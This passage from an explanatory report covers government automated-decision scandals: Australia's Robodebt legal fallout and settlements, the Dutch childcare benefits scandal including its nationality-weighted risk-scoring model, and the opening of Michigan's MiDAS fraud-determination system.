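Meanwhile people were challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own. The first level of the tribunal heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, the law professor Terry Carney, sitting as a tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and was unlawful. He had invited the department to the hearing and sent it questions of law in advance. The department replied with a written submission that left two of the questions unanswered, and sent nobody to the hearing.

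Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first level made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for income averaging and about 114 accepting it in the particular case, according to a count repeated in Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). Some of these decisions came after the scheme had ended. DHS corrected each debt as the tribunal directed but kept averaging other people's incomes, on the ground that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

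DHS never appealed to the tribunal's second level, which usually publishes its decisions. From there, a court could have settled the question. DHS's lawyers often found no error of law to appeal against, effectively admitting that the tribunal was right. Kyrou recounts that in May 2018 one official recommended against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the lack of appeals shielded DSS from bad publicity.

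Individual appeals would probably not have stopped the scheme in any case. The 431 decisions were about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation that people needed to challenge. The Administrative Review Council could have looked for a pattern across cases, but it had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also launched Robodebt.

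In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks also criticised the scheme's legal basis in public, at a conference. A DHS lawyer there emailed summaries to Musolino as Hanks spoke, and Musolino sent Campbell an account that evening. Neither Musolino nor Campbell sought outside advice.

### A draft that stayed a draft

Campbell moved from DHS to head DSS in September 2017, and Renée Leon succeeded her at DHS. In February 2018 Musolino told Leon about a later decision by Carney that criticised the scheme. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no, and the Royal Commission thought it reasonable for a new head of department to believe her chief counsel.

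Kristin Lumley, an official at DSS, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, but her superiors had refused to let her seek outside advice. In July 2018 a more senior colleague, Allyson Essex, allowed it. On 14 August the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice that DSS could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging their employer's figures.

DSS paid the bill but never asked the firm to finalise the advice. Lumley compiled a chronology of the legal opinions and asked again in December what was happening. Essex said she had told two senior colleagues about the draft, but both denied it and the Royal Commission believed them. The Commission suggested that she may have hesitated because the advice would be so awkward for Campbell. The officials who requested advice conventionally decided what to do with it, so a single manager could leave this draft in a folder while DHS continued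 to raise debts. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes the finding that DHS should have gone to the Solicitor-General sooner if DSS had shared the draft.

### How the scheme ended

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, which DHS could not ignore as it had ignored the tribunal. On 27 March lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor advised that she had good prospects of winning. DHS then dropped her debt and so avoided a ruling, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports.

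That same month the Ombudsman was preparing a follow-up report, and his draft raised the question of whether Robodebt was legal. Leon told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the passage. She received the advice on Masterton's case two days before he gave her the final version, but she did not correct her statement. The Royal Commission found the statement misleading.

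DHS took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions. He advised on 24 September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. Leon received the advice that day. The minister, Stuart Robert, learned of it on 29 October and DSS on 7 November. The Royal Commission did not think Leon had acted in bad faith, and attributed the delay partly to a culture that discouraged people from passing on bad news.

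Leon testified that Robert responded, "Legal advice is just advice." Robert denied dismissing the advice and said he took it to Morrison, by then prime minister, "within two hours", according to InQld's *Ex-minister tells inquiry he defended robodebt policy even when he had doubts* (2023). The Royal Commission gave little weight to the disputed remark. It was more critical of Robert's earlier interviews, in which he had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports his explanation that a minister is responsible for "holding the cabinet line" until legal advice arrives. The Royal Commission answered that Cabinet solidarity obliges ministers to support a policy but not to make false statements about it.

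On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. The government then settled a second Federal Court case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. The government never had to defend the method at a full hearing.

### The settlements

Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the case, and the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, for about A$112 million on top of the refunds. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that 54 percent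 of settlement payments were below A$300 and a quarter were below A$50.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) quotes his remark that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He had not seen many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. Two members of the class action used those documents to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office by knowingly or recklessly acting outside the law.

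The government settled again. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 approval and approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. People who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died can also claim if the debt materially contributed to the death. Beach was approving a compromise and made no finding of misfeasance, but he thought the case for it was stronger from 2017, once the problems were plain. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments will run from October 2026 to March 2027 and the individual ones will start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the first debts.

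### How many people and how much money

Published figures for the number of people affected vary widely because they count different groups.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches in the records of the first three financial years, with some people possibly counted twice |
| About 648,000 | Members of the class action in 2021, including people whose debts did not come from averaging |
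| About 433,000 | People against whom the government unlawfully claimed a debt |
| About 381,000 | People from whom it collected some of that money |
| About 125,000 | People who registered for the 2026 settlement |

Beach gives a lower figure of about 116,000 for registrations, probably because he was counting before the late ones.

The Royal Commission reported that the government refunded A$746 million and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The second figure appears to include the first, since Beach puts the unlawful debts at a total of A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. People therefore never paid roughly A$1 billion of what the government had demanded.

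The scheme lost money. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million, less than a tenth of what budgets had assumed. Running, suspending and winding back the scheme cost A$971 million, leaving a net cost of about A$565 million. The 2026 settlement could raise this to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which is close to the sum of the two settlements and all the unlawful debts. That total includes money the government was never owed, so the lower figure is a better measure of the scheme's cost to the budget.

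### Operation Myrtleford

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. The NACC began its investigation, Operation Myrtleford, in April 2025 and heard witnesses in private. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell, for misleading DSS in 2015, and Wilson, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, another DSS official, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to the NACC were not admissible in a criminal trial.

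These results do not overturn most of the Royal Commission's criticisms. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of them and said that serious maladministration is often not corruption as the law defines it. But the two bodies disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew in February 2015 that the plan needed legislation and did not ask why the March version said otherwise. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him this use of averaging was established practice. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he had relied on his officials and the Cabinet process, and did not think he should have noticed the change. It blamed the two departments, DSS in particular.

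Campbell accepted at the Royal Commission that the Cabinet proposal was apt to mislead, but called her failure to correct it an "oversight". The Commission found this implausible given her experience and concluded that she stayed silent because the savings depended on averaging. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which the Labor government wrote after replacing the Coalition, assigns "ultimate responsibility" to the former ministers.

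In its closing observations, the National Anti-Corruption Commission named the main factors behind Withnell's conduct. It said his branch was profoundly ignorant of social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers. It also said the timetable was unrealistic, and that Golightly put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the measure on time and in line with the early cost predictions. In Wilson's case, the Commission pointed out that she failed to check in 2015 that the scheme would be lawful, and that she later supported DHS when she could have told the Ombudsman what had happened.

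It also thought that competent, independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision would very likely have stopped the scheme, at least until Parliament changed the law. The Clayton Utz draft is a reason for some caution, since DSS obtained such advice in 2018 and debts continued for another 15 months. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said the advice should have to go to Cabinet with the proposal, so that a department could not keep it to itself.

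## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this practice for eight years. In Australia, the government gave up the equally harsh practice of income averaging once its lawyers expected to lose in court. The Dutch tax administration also treated many of the parents as fraudsters, and from 2013 to 2019 it used a machine-learning model to score risk and choose which applications its staff should check. The repayment rule was separate from this model and older than it, and officials could apply the rule to any parent, however they had picked the case.

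Most of the evidence comes from two reports of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. For *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented Injustice", a committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath about what they had known. For *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to People and the Law", a second committee held a full inquiry into why the scandal had happened and examined the data systems that the first committee had left out.

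### A benefit paid in advance

The childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay for a nursery or childminder. The share depends on income, and parents with the lowest incomes get most of their costs back. The Benefits Service, a branch of the tax administration under the Ministry of Finance, pays the benefit. During the scandal, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment made the policy and supplied the budget.

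Parents applied with an estimate of their income for the year, and the service started paying an advance. After the year ended, it set the final amount based on the family's actual income, working hours and hours of childcare. Parents who had earned more than expected had to repay what they had been overpaid. Repayments were therefore a normal part of the benefit, even for people who had done nothing wrong.

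The benefit payments became dangerous for parents because the checks came so late. Between 2005 and 2010 the government deliberately prioritised paying on time over checking whether people were entitled to the money. Until late 2011 the benefits computer system could check claims only after payment, sometimes five years later. By then parents had spent the money on childcare, and they could have repeated a mistake in their claims every year without knowing.

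Staff saw early on that many of these were honest mistakes. In June 2009 a member of the service's management wrote that people failed to report changes partly because the rules were complicated and they did not know them. That August an internal team found many individual cases of fraud, but little reason to suspect structural fraud. It also reported that staff might sense something was wrong with a case but still follow their instructions.

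### All or nothing

The Childcare Act required parents to have a written contract with the childcare provider, and detailed rules specified its contents, from the hourly rate to the child's date of birth. Parliament did not say what should happen to parents who met most but not all of the conditions. In December 2009 an official at the Benefits Service proposed an answer in a memo about parents who had not paid their own share of a childminder's bill. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry reproduces the memo's two arguments.

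The first relied on a dictionary, which defines *tegemoetkoming*, the Act's word for the benefit, as partial compensation. The official reasoned that a parent who pays nothing has had all her costs covered, so what she has received is not the benefit the Act describes.

The second argument was arithmetical, as an invented example shows. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent, leaving the parent to pay €1,000. If she pays none of that, the childminder receives only €9,000. On this argument, €9,000 is then the true cost, and the benefit should be 90 percent of it, or €8,100. This leaves her a share of €900, which she hasn't paid either, so the true cost falls again. After 57 rounds the benefit drops below €24, too little for the service to pay out, and she is entitled to nothing.

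This works only for a parent who pays nothing. If she pays €800 of her €1,000 share, the same calculation gives a cost of €8,000, of which she has paid a tenth, and a benefit of €7,200. The service nevertheless decided that a parent who could not show she had paid her full share would lose the whole benefit. The table compares what she would have to repay because of the missing €200.

| How the service treats the missing €200 | She repays |
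|---|---|
| It pays 90 percent of the €9,800 that the childminder actually received | €180 |
| It recovers no more than her own contribution | At most €1,000 |
| It follows the memo's arithmetic | €1,800 |
| All or nothing | €9,000 |

The service later applied the rule to paperwork as well, so a missing signature could cost a parent the full amount even if she had paid every bill. Real demands often covered several years and ran to tens of thousands of euros. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the 2024 inquiry, mentioned a demand letter for €125,000, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents its findings*.

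Before adopting the rule, the service asked the state's lawyer for advice. He replied on 18 December 2009 that it could reduce the benefit of a parent who had not contributed, but should assess each case individually. The Tweede Kamer's 2020 committee notes that he also thought a proportional award was possible. But he called the strict approach "arguable", as long as parents then got a chance to prove their costs. The service chose the strict approach and argued for it in court.

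### The court confirms the rule

The highest court for benefit cases, a division of the Council of State, accepted the service's reading in August 2011 in the case of a parent without proper records. In December 2012 it extended this reading to parents who could account for part of their costs. It had already ruled in 2008, in a case about housing benefit, that the service had no discretion to recover less than the full amount of an overpayment. Together, these rulings meant that a parent with a small gap in her records had been entitled to nothing and that the service had to recover everything she had received. The legislature had not clearly chosen either result.

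Some tax officials were uneasy about full recovery. In October 2012 they warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, that it would leave a large group of parents who had used a childminding agency called De Appelbloesem repaying one or two years' salary. Weekers preferred to recover only the parents' own contributions, and on 17 December he approved a plan to do so even if the tax service won its case. It won two days later, and his officials then told him they had to follow the law.

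The judgment also allowed a childminder to return the parent's contribution as a gift if both had signed for it. This made the childcare free, yet a parent who had made the same arrangement without a signed document lost the entire benefit.

Tax officials spent the next few months trying to persuade the Ministry of Social Affairs to change the rules. In a note to their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, the ministry's officials advised leaving the system alone now that the court had confirmed it, and he agreed. The note also mentioned large repayments, and he later told the 2020 committee that he regretted not asking about them. Peter Veld, who ran the tax administration, held up recovery for months before it began in June 2013. He said afterwards that officials must sometimes simply refuse.

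In late 2014 tax officials, whose agency would collect the money, tried again to reduce the amount parents had to repay. They proposed basing the benefit on what parents had actually paid, possibly with a fine on top. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported the idea and was willing to raise it with Asscher if the two ministries could not agree. The ministries could not agree, but Wiebes forgot to raise it, and his officials did not remind him.

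The way the service collected debts made the rule harsher still. Normally a parent could ask for a payment plan based on what she could afford, and after two years the tax administration stopped actively pursuing the rest. If it thought the debt arose from "intent or gross negligence", it refused such a plan and the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. On the €9,000 in the example, that is €375 a month, more than a fifth of an annual income of €20,000. If she fell behind, officials could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

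Between 2012 and 2019 the tax administration gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people, often for reporting late that childcare had stopped. A later review found that 94 percent of the labels in a sample were unjustified by the standards of 2020, because the reason was missing, the evidence was weak or nobody had explained the decision properly to the parents. In a February 2016 memo, officials proposed giving the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The 2020 committee did not learn what happened to the proposal.

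### Anger over fraud

The government had begun to count on money from fighting fraud before the public anger of 2013. The coalition agreement of 2010 included €180 million from tougher enforcement across social security, a figure that the 2024 inquiry traced to a misreading of statistics on welfare fraud. In the spring of 2011, the tax administration estimated that childcare benefit could contribute €10 million a year. Later that year, under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's department, the Ministry of Social Affairs raised this to €25 million without showing where the extra money would come from. Several witnesses told the 2020 committee that this target barely changed the checks on childcare benefit.

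On 21 April 2013 the television programme *Brandpunt* reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim Dutch benefits. The gang had claimed housing and healthcare benefit, not childcare benefit, but politicians wanted tougher action on all three. In June Weekers visited the Benefits Service and told its staff that for him "enough is enough". The tax administration set up a management team for fighting fraud, and the cabinet formed a committee on fraud under Prime Minister Mark Rutte. Minutes of the management team's first meeting record that the good would suffer along with the bad and that the team should prevent this as far as possible, but they do not record how.

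The cabinet committee also confirmed that every new anti-fraud measure needed a business case. In its letter to parliament that autumn, it distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. By then the Benefits Service had begun its own campaign.

### Fraud work that had to pay for itself

In the summer of 2013 the finance ministry's budget inspectors asked for extra revenue from fighting fraud. Minutes from July record that the cabinet was still looking for money and that one manager urged colleagues to bring forward business cases. The Benefits Service got €25 million a year for more checks, separate from the €25 million target set in 2011. Another €8 million went to the Ministry of the Interior for related work. The Ministry of Social Affairs paid half of the €33 million from its childcare budget, and the Ministry of the Interior paid the other half from its housing benefit budget.

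Both ministries expected the checks to save at least as much as they had paid. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the service, testified that they very explicitly wanted their money back in the form of benefits not paid out. The service hired about 100 people for this work from 2014 and reported its results to the ministries until 2018.

The new teams found little fraud, so they covered their cost by finding faulty applications. If those 100 people had to bring in the whole €25 million, each had to stop €250,000 in payments a year. In the invented case above, each would need to find almost 1,400 parents under a proportional rule but only 28 under the all-or-nothing rule. The service had adopted the all-or-nothing rule years earlier, so this target cannot have been the reason for it, but the rule must have made the target much easier to reach.

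By September 2018 the service was falling short, so it decided on 2,000 extra checks to find more money to withhold. The checks covered people who received more than €20,000 a year in benefits, most of whom had low incomes. Managers staffed them by moving people out of the department that handled objections, and in December they postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay made parents wait longer to get their money back, and it helped that year's accounts by moving the reversal of wrongful recoveries into the next year.

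Monique van de Bospoort, the manager responsible, said the service already wanted to get rid of the business case, but thought the ministries would be easier to persuade if it met the target one more time. The target was hard to meet partly because the service had become better at preventing incorrect applications. This left fewer errors for staff to catch, and the business case counted only the errors they caught.

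An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded in 2020 that this kind of funding produced "moral corruption" in public bodies. It argued that an official who topped up his salary with the fines he imposed would be corrupt, and that here a whole organisation had a similar interest. Weekers replied that there was nothing wrong with a business case as long as nobody treated it as a target. The events of 2018 suggest that it is hard to avoid treating it as one when an agency has to report the result to those who paid for it.

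### The risk-scoring model

The service began planning its model in 2012 to find the applications most likely to contain errors before it paid them, so that parents would face fewer large repayments later. It hired the consultancy Deloitte, which presented a plan on 12 April 2013, and managers agreed to a pilot four days later. After the *Brandpunt* broadcast, they decided to speed up the work. Staff developed, tested and launched the model over a long weekend, between 27 and 30 April. Nobody wrote a functional design or assessed the effects on privacy.

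The model learned from applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each application by weighing together several dozen characteristics that experienced employees had suggested. For childcare benefit, the characteristics included income, whether the parent was single, and when the person received their citizen service number. The government issues this number at birth or on arrival, so an adult with a recent number has probably immigrated. For housing benefit, the characteristics included the number of times a person had moved, the floor space per person, and whether the rent was divisible by ten.

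One characteristic was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and lacking it raised the score. Foreigners with a valid residence permit are also entitled to these benefits. The Dutch data protection authority found that the service had used nationality this way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It called this discriminatory because the service had no objective reason to treat people differently by nationality. The model distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, so a second nationality did not affect a Dutch citizen's score.

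A separate computer system calculated the benefit from the parent's own data and decided most applications automatically. An application with a high score went to an employee, who could ask the parent for extra evidence, so the model did not stop anyone's benefit by itself. The employee could also look up the applicant's nationality. The service had no legal basis for storing second nationalities, but in January 2020 the system still held those of 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

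A high score meant that an application was more likely to contain an error. But the service had not defined the model's aims consistently, and it confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. In 2016 Deloitte concluded that the service lacked an understanding of risk scores. Deloitte also warned that nobody was retraining the model regularly, although staff were relying on the scores for more and more purposes.

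The training examples were also weak because they came from earlier checks. A model trained on such examples tends to flag the kinds of people staff have already checked and overlook those nobody examined. Staff were also judging applications under very strict rules, so a case marked "incorrect" might have involved only a missing document. Retraining the model more often would not have fixed these problems and might have made them worse.

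The 2024 inquiry also reprints figures from the service that compare the applicants it ranked as the highest risk with the rest.

| Characteristic | Highest-risk group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Family income below €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |

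People without Dutch nationality were almost five times as common in the highest-risk group, but the gap for people with low incomes was even larger. The inquiry attributes these figures to an older selection method called "hot/hor", short for "high benefit, high risk", which picked out anyone with more than €20,000 a year in benefits. The tax administration had borrowed this simple rule from its checks on sales tax, where large claims come from large businesses, but among benefit recipients it selected the poor. The government conceded in 2021 that the pattern was partly due to low earners getting the highest benefits, and that it could not rule out bias in the model as well.

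The model is also distinct from a points system that officials sketched in 2010 to refine the hot/hor selection. The points system gave 10 points for a foreign nationality, 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one and 50 for being in debt restructuring, and subtracted 50 for having savings. These weights appear as an example in a memo that predates the Deloitte model by three years.

### Group investigations and the fraud list

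Many of the families whose cases became famous came to the Benefits Service's attention through the childcare agency they used. In August 2013 the tax administration created a team called CAF to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. When the team suspected an agency, the Benefits Service could stop the benefits of all its clients and demand proof from each of them. Managers assumed, without figures to support it, that 80 percent of these parents would be in the wrong and 20 percent innocent. Veld accepted the approach knowing it would harm innocent parents.

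In February 2014 managers also lowered the standard for stopping a benefit from "serious doubt" to "reasonable doubt". The service had already decided not to send reminders to parents who did not reply. The team's weekly reports, one of which used the phrase "Licence to disturb", gave the 2020 committee the impression that the team's staff did not expect parents to act in good faith.

The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned an agency in Eindhoven. The service stopped the benefits of the agency's clients in 2014, and the National Ombudsman later examined the treatment of 232 of the families. The tax administration consulted its own investigators and the public prosecutor and concluded that the agency had not committed fraud, but it carried on anyway. A parent could have to repay several years of benefit because of one missing document. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that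 the service could suspend benefits on suspicion but had no right to stop them. That same month one of the service's legal experts told its managers that it had made mistakes and ought to compensate the parents. The managers did not change the policy or tell Wiebes.

A related project turned a benefit meant to help parents afford childcare into a way to punish the businesses that provided it. In 2013 the Ministry of Social Affairs planned to drive poor-quality childminding agencies out of business. One of its two methods was to stop the benefits of parents with faulty paperwork, so that the agency lost its income. The ministry called them "fraudulent parents" in its plan, although it also noted that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. Asscher approved the project but later said he had not realised it worked this way.

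The fraud signalling list, known by its Dutch initials FSV, was a database in which tax officials recorded tips, suspicions, proven fraud and requests for information from other agencies. It did not calculate a score. From November 2013 to February 2020 it held records on at least 244,273 people. Other branches of the tax administration entered most of them, and the Benefits Service entered 9,084. About 4,500 employees had access, and some could see that a person was on the list but not why.

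Staff did not routinely verify these records or update them when a suspicion proved false, and people stayed on the list for nearly five years on average. An entry could lead to manual checks on every application, and the tax administration sometimes refused people debt relief because of it. At least 400 people waited more than a year for a final decision on their benefit. Nobody told people they were on the list, even if they asked, so they could not object.

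| | Risk-scoring model | Group investigations | Fraud signalling list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it was | A machine-learning model | Teams of officials | A database of tips and suspicions |
| Whom it picked out | Applicants with a high score | All clients of a suspected agency | Anyone whom an official entered |
| What followed | A manual check | Benefits stopped, proof demanded | Extra checks, refusals of debt relief |

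The three overlapped in practice. CAF used the model's scores to see whether an agency had many high-risk clients, though it did not choose its cases with the model. In 2014, managers also decided to use CAF's files to improve their risk selection. The service also gave scores to joint inspection teams, and in 2018 it agreed to supply indicators based on them to SyRI, a national system for linking data about possible fraud. A court declared SyRI unlawful two years later. Sharing the scores in these ways was a clear case of function creep, because the service had built the model to check applications for the benefits it administered.

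### What the inquiries found

The Ombudsman reported on CAF 11 in August 2017 and recommended compensation. Ministers treated the case as isolated for almost two more years. A month after the report, Wiebes assured parliament in writing that there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic. In November 2019 Donner's committee found "institutional bias" in the case.

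In October 2019 the Council of State also gave up the all-or-nothing reading it had upheld since 2011. Earlier that month, two junior ministers had decided to prepare a proportional rule, which took effect on 25 December.

The data protection authority reported in July 2020 on the service's use of nationality and fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021. It found three violations: the service stored second nationalities, used nationality as an indicator in its model, and searched by nationality when investigating organised fraud. In a separate investigation, the authority found that the tax administration had no legal basis for how it processed personal data in the fraud signalling list.

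The Tweede Kamer's 2020 committee concluded that the tax administration, the legislature and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Parliament and the cabinet had passed a law with no provision for hardship, officials had run the benefit as a mass process, and judges had neglected their duty to protect individuals. When presenting the report, the committee's chairman said that ministers and top officials had had several chances to prevent or repair the harm (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). The report is little help in judging the model because the committee's terms of reference left out blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles.

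The cabinet had resigned by the time parliament debated the report, according to a speaker in the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021). The government had decided in 2020 to compensate parents. It later added a lump sum, to be paid quickly, and widened the compensation scheme, as set out in Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021).

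The 2024 inquiry again blamed all three branches of the state, but it was harder on parliament. Members had approved bad laws, failed to fix them and, together with journalists, pressed for a tougher line on fraud. The inquiry also concluded that the risk-based checks had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. The English version of the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) describes the proceeds of wrongly paid benefits as an incentive to look for more fraud, "even where none existed", and says the same thing could happen again "tomorrow".

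These reports do not give a single number of victims. The 232 families of CAF 11 are a small part of the total. The 25,000 to 35,000 people labelled "intent or gross negligence" include some who owed money on other benefits, and most people on the fraud signalling list had nothing to do with childcare benefit. The groups also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

### How much of the harm came from the model

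The ministry could not give the 2024 inquiry the model's inputs, the complete model or the results of its runs, and the inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked, so nobody can say how many parents faced a demand because of their score. The order of events still gives some indication of the model's role. The first large recoveries date from 2008 to 2010, the all-or-nothing rule from 2009 and the court's approval from 2011. The Appelbloesem parents had used their childminders years before the model existed. In CAF 11, officials picked the families because of the agency they used.

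The harm done by a model that selects cases for checking is limited by the harm the check itself can do. A parent with a high score and €200 missing repaid €9,000 under the actual rule, whereas a proportional rule would have required her to find her documents, wait longer for her money and repay €180. Without the model, staff would still have had the hot/hor selection, which singled out many of the same low-income parents, and would have applied the same rule to them.

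The model still made things worse. After 2014 the new teams worked mainly on the applications it selected, and they had a financial target. It also directed them towards people with low incomes and high benefits, who had the most to lose under the all-or-nothing approach. Treating people as suspect because they were not Dutch was wrong whether or not they later had to repay anything. Both the cabinet and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights have since concluded that there was institutional racism at the tax administration.

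Budget pressure explains the target, the extra checks in 2018 and the postponed objections better than it explains the all-or-nothing rule, which tax officials tried more than once to soften. The government replaced the rule by decree ten years after an official proposed doing so in a memo.

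## MiDAS: automated fraud findings in Michigan

When Dutch tax officials proposed automating judgments about people's intent in 2016, Michigan had already tried this and abandoned it. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find that tens of thousands of people had deliberately misled the agency to get benefits. MiDAS was rule-based and followed "logic trees" that the agency had written. Federal judge David Lawson called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, which gives the fullest account of how the system worked.

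### A new computer for an agency in debt

American states run their own unemployment insurance. Employers pay a tax into a trust fund, which pays weekly benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 percent. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state cut $3 billion of spending between 2009 and 2011. Around the same time, the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

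The agency also needed a new computer system to replace its 30-year-old mainframe, and MiDAS did the ordinary work of collecting employers' taxes and paying benefits. OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service, more accurate data and better security among the system's goals. After the launch, a notice in InsuranceNewsNet's *New unemployment insurance system open for business* (2013) told claimants that they could now manage their accounts online. Estimates of the system's cost range from $47 million to $52 million.

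Catching fraud was nevertheless part of the plan from the start. The agency's 2011 contract with the software company FAST Enterprises covered fraud investigation, overpayments, collections and the seizure of tax refunds. Carr also lists reducing fraud and raising revenue among the aims. Enforcement was therefore not a later addition to MiDAS, but the agency did change how it decided that someone had committed fraud.

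Some of that change followed advice from CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company the state had hired to help plan the project. CSG urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. It also recommended several protections for claimants, most of which the agency left out.

| What CSG recommended | What the agency did |
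|---|---|
| Offer fewer answers on the fraud questionnaire that lead to a finding of no fraud | Wrote a new form with multiple-choice answers that could incriminate the claimant |
| State the evidence, the possible overpayment and the penalty on the form | Left these out |
| Make clear that answering is not voluntary | Did not warn that silence would lead to a finding of fraud |
| Have the program recommend a decision for an examiner to review | Let the program issue decisions itself |

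Even CSG's version would have made it harder for examiners to disagree with the program, by requiring a manager's approval, but someone would at least have looked at the case.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

A typical accusation went through six steps.

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and flagged discrepancies. Staff could also open a fraud case themselves, for instance when an employer said that a former worker had quit and so did not qualify.
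2. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic communication had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the logic trees required a finding that the person had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program had no means of working out what anyone had intended.
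4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night. The person got two notices with the same title and form number, plus a list of what they owed. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but not why it thought they had done this on purpose.
5. The person had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.
6. If there was no appeal, MiDAS demanded the money. It then had state and federal tax refunds intercepted, and if these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

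Many people missed the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account the following May and, a year after that, treated her failure to reply as grounds for finding that she had committed fraud. It had emailed her to check the account, but she was no longer claiming benefits and admitted that she regularly deleted such messages. Kristen Mendyk had chosen paper mail, which the agency sent to an address she had left. Several later letters came back undelivered. People had agreed to keep their addresses current or to check their accounts, so the agency could say that they were partly at fault. Failing to read a letter may justify a reminder or a stopped payment, but it is poor evidence that someone lied a year or two earlier.

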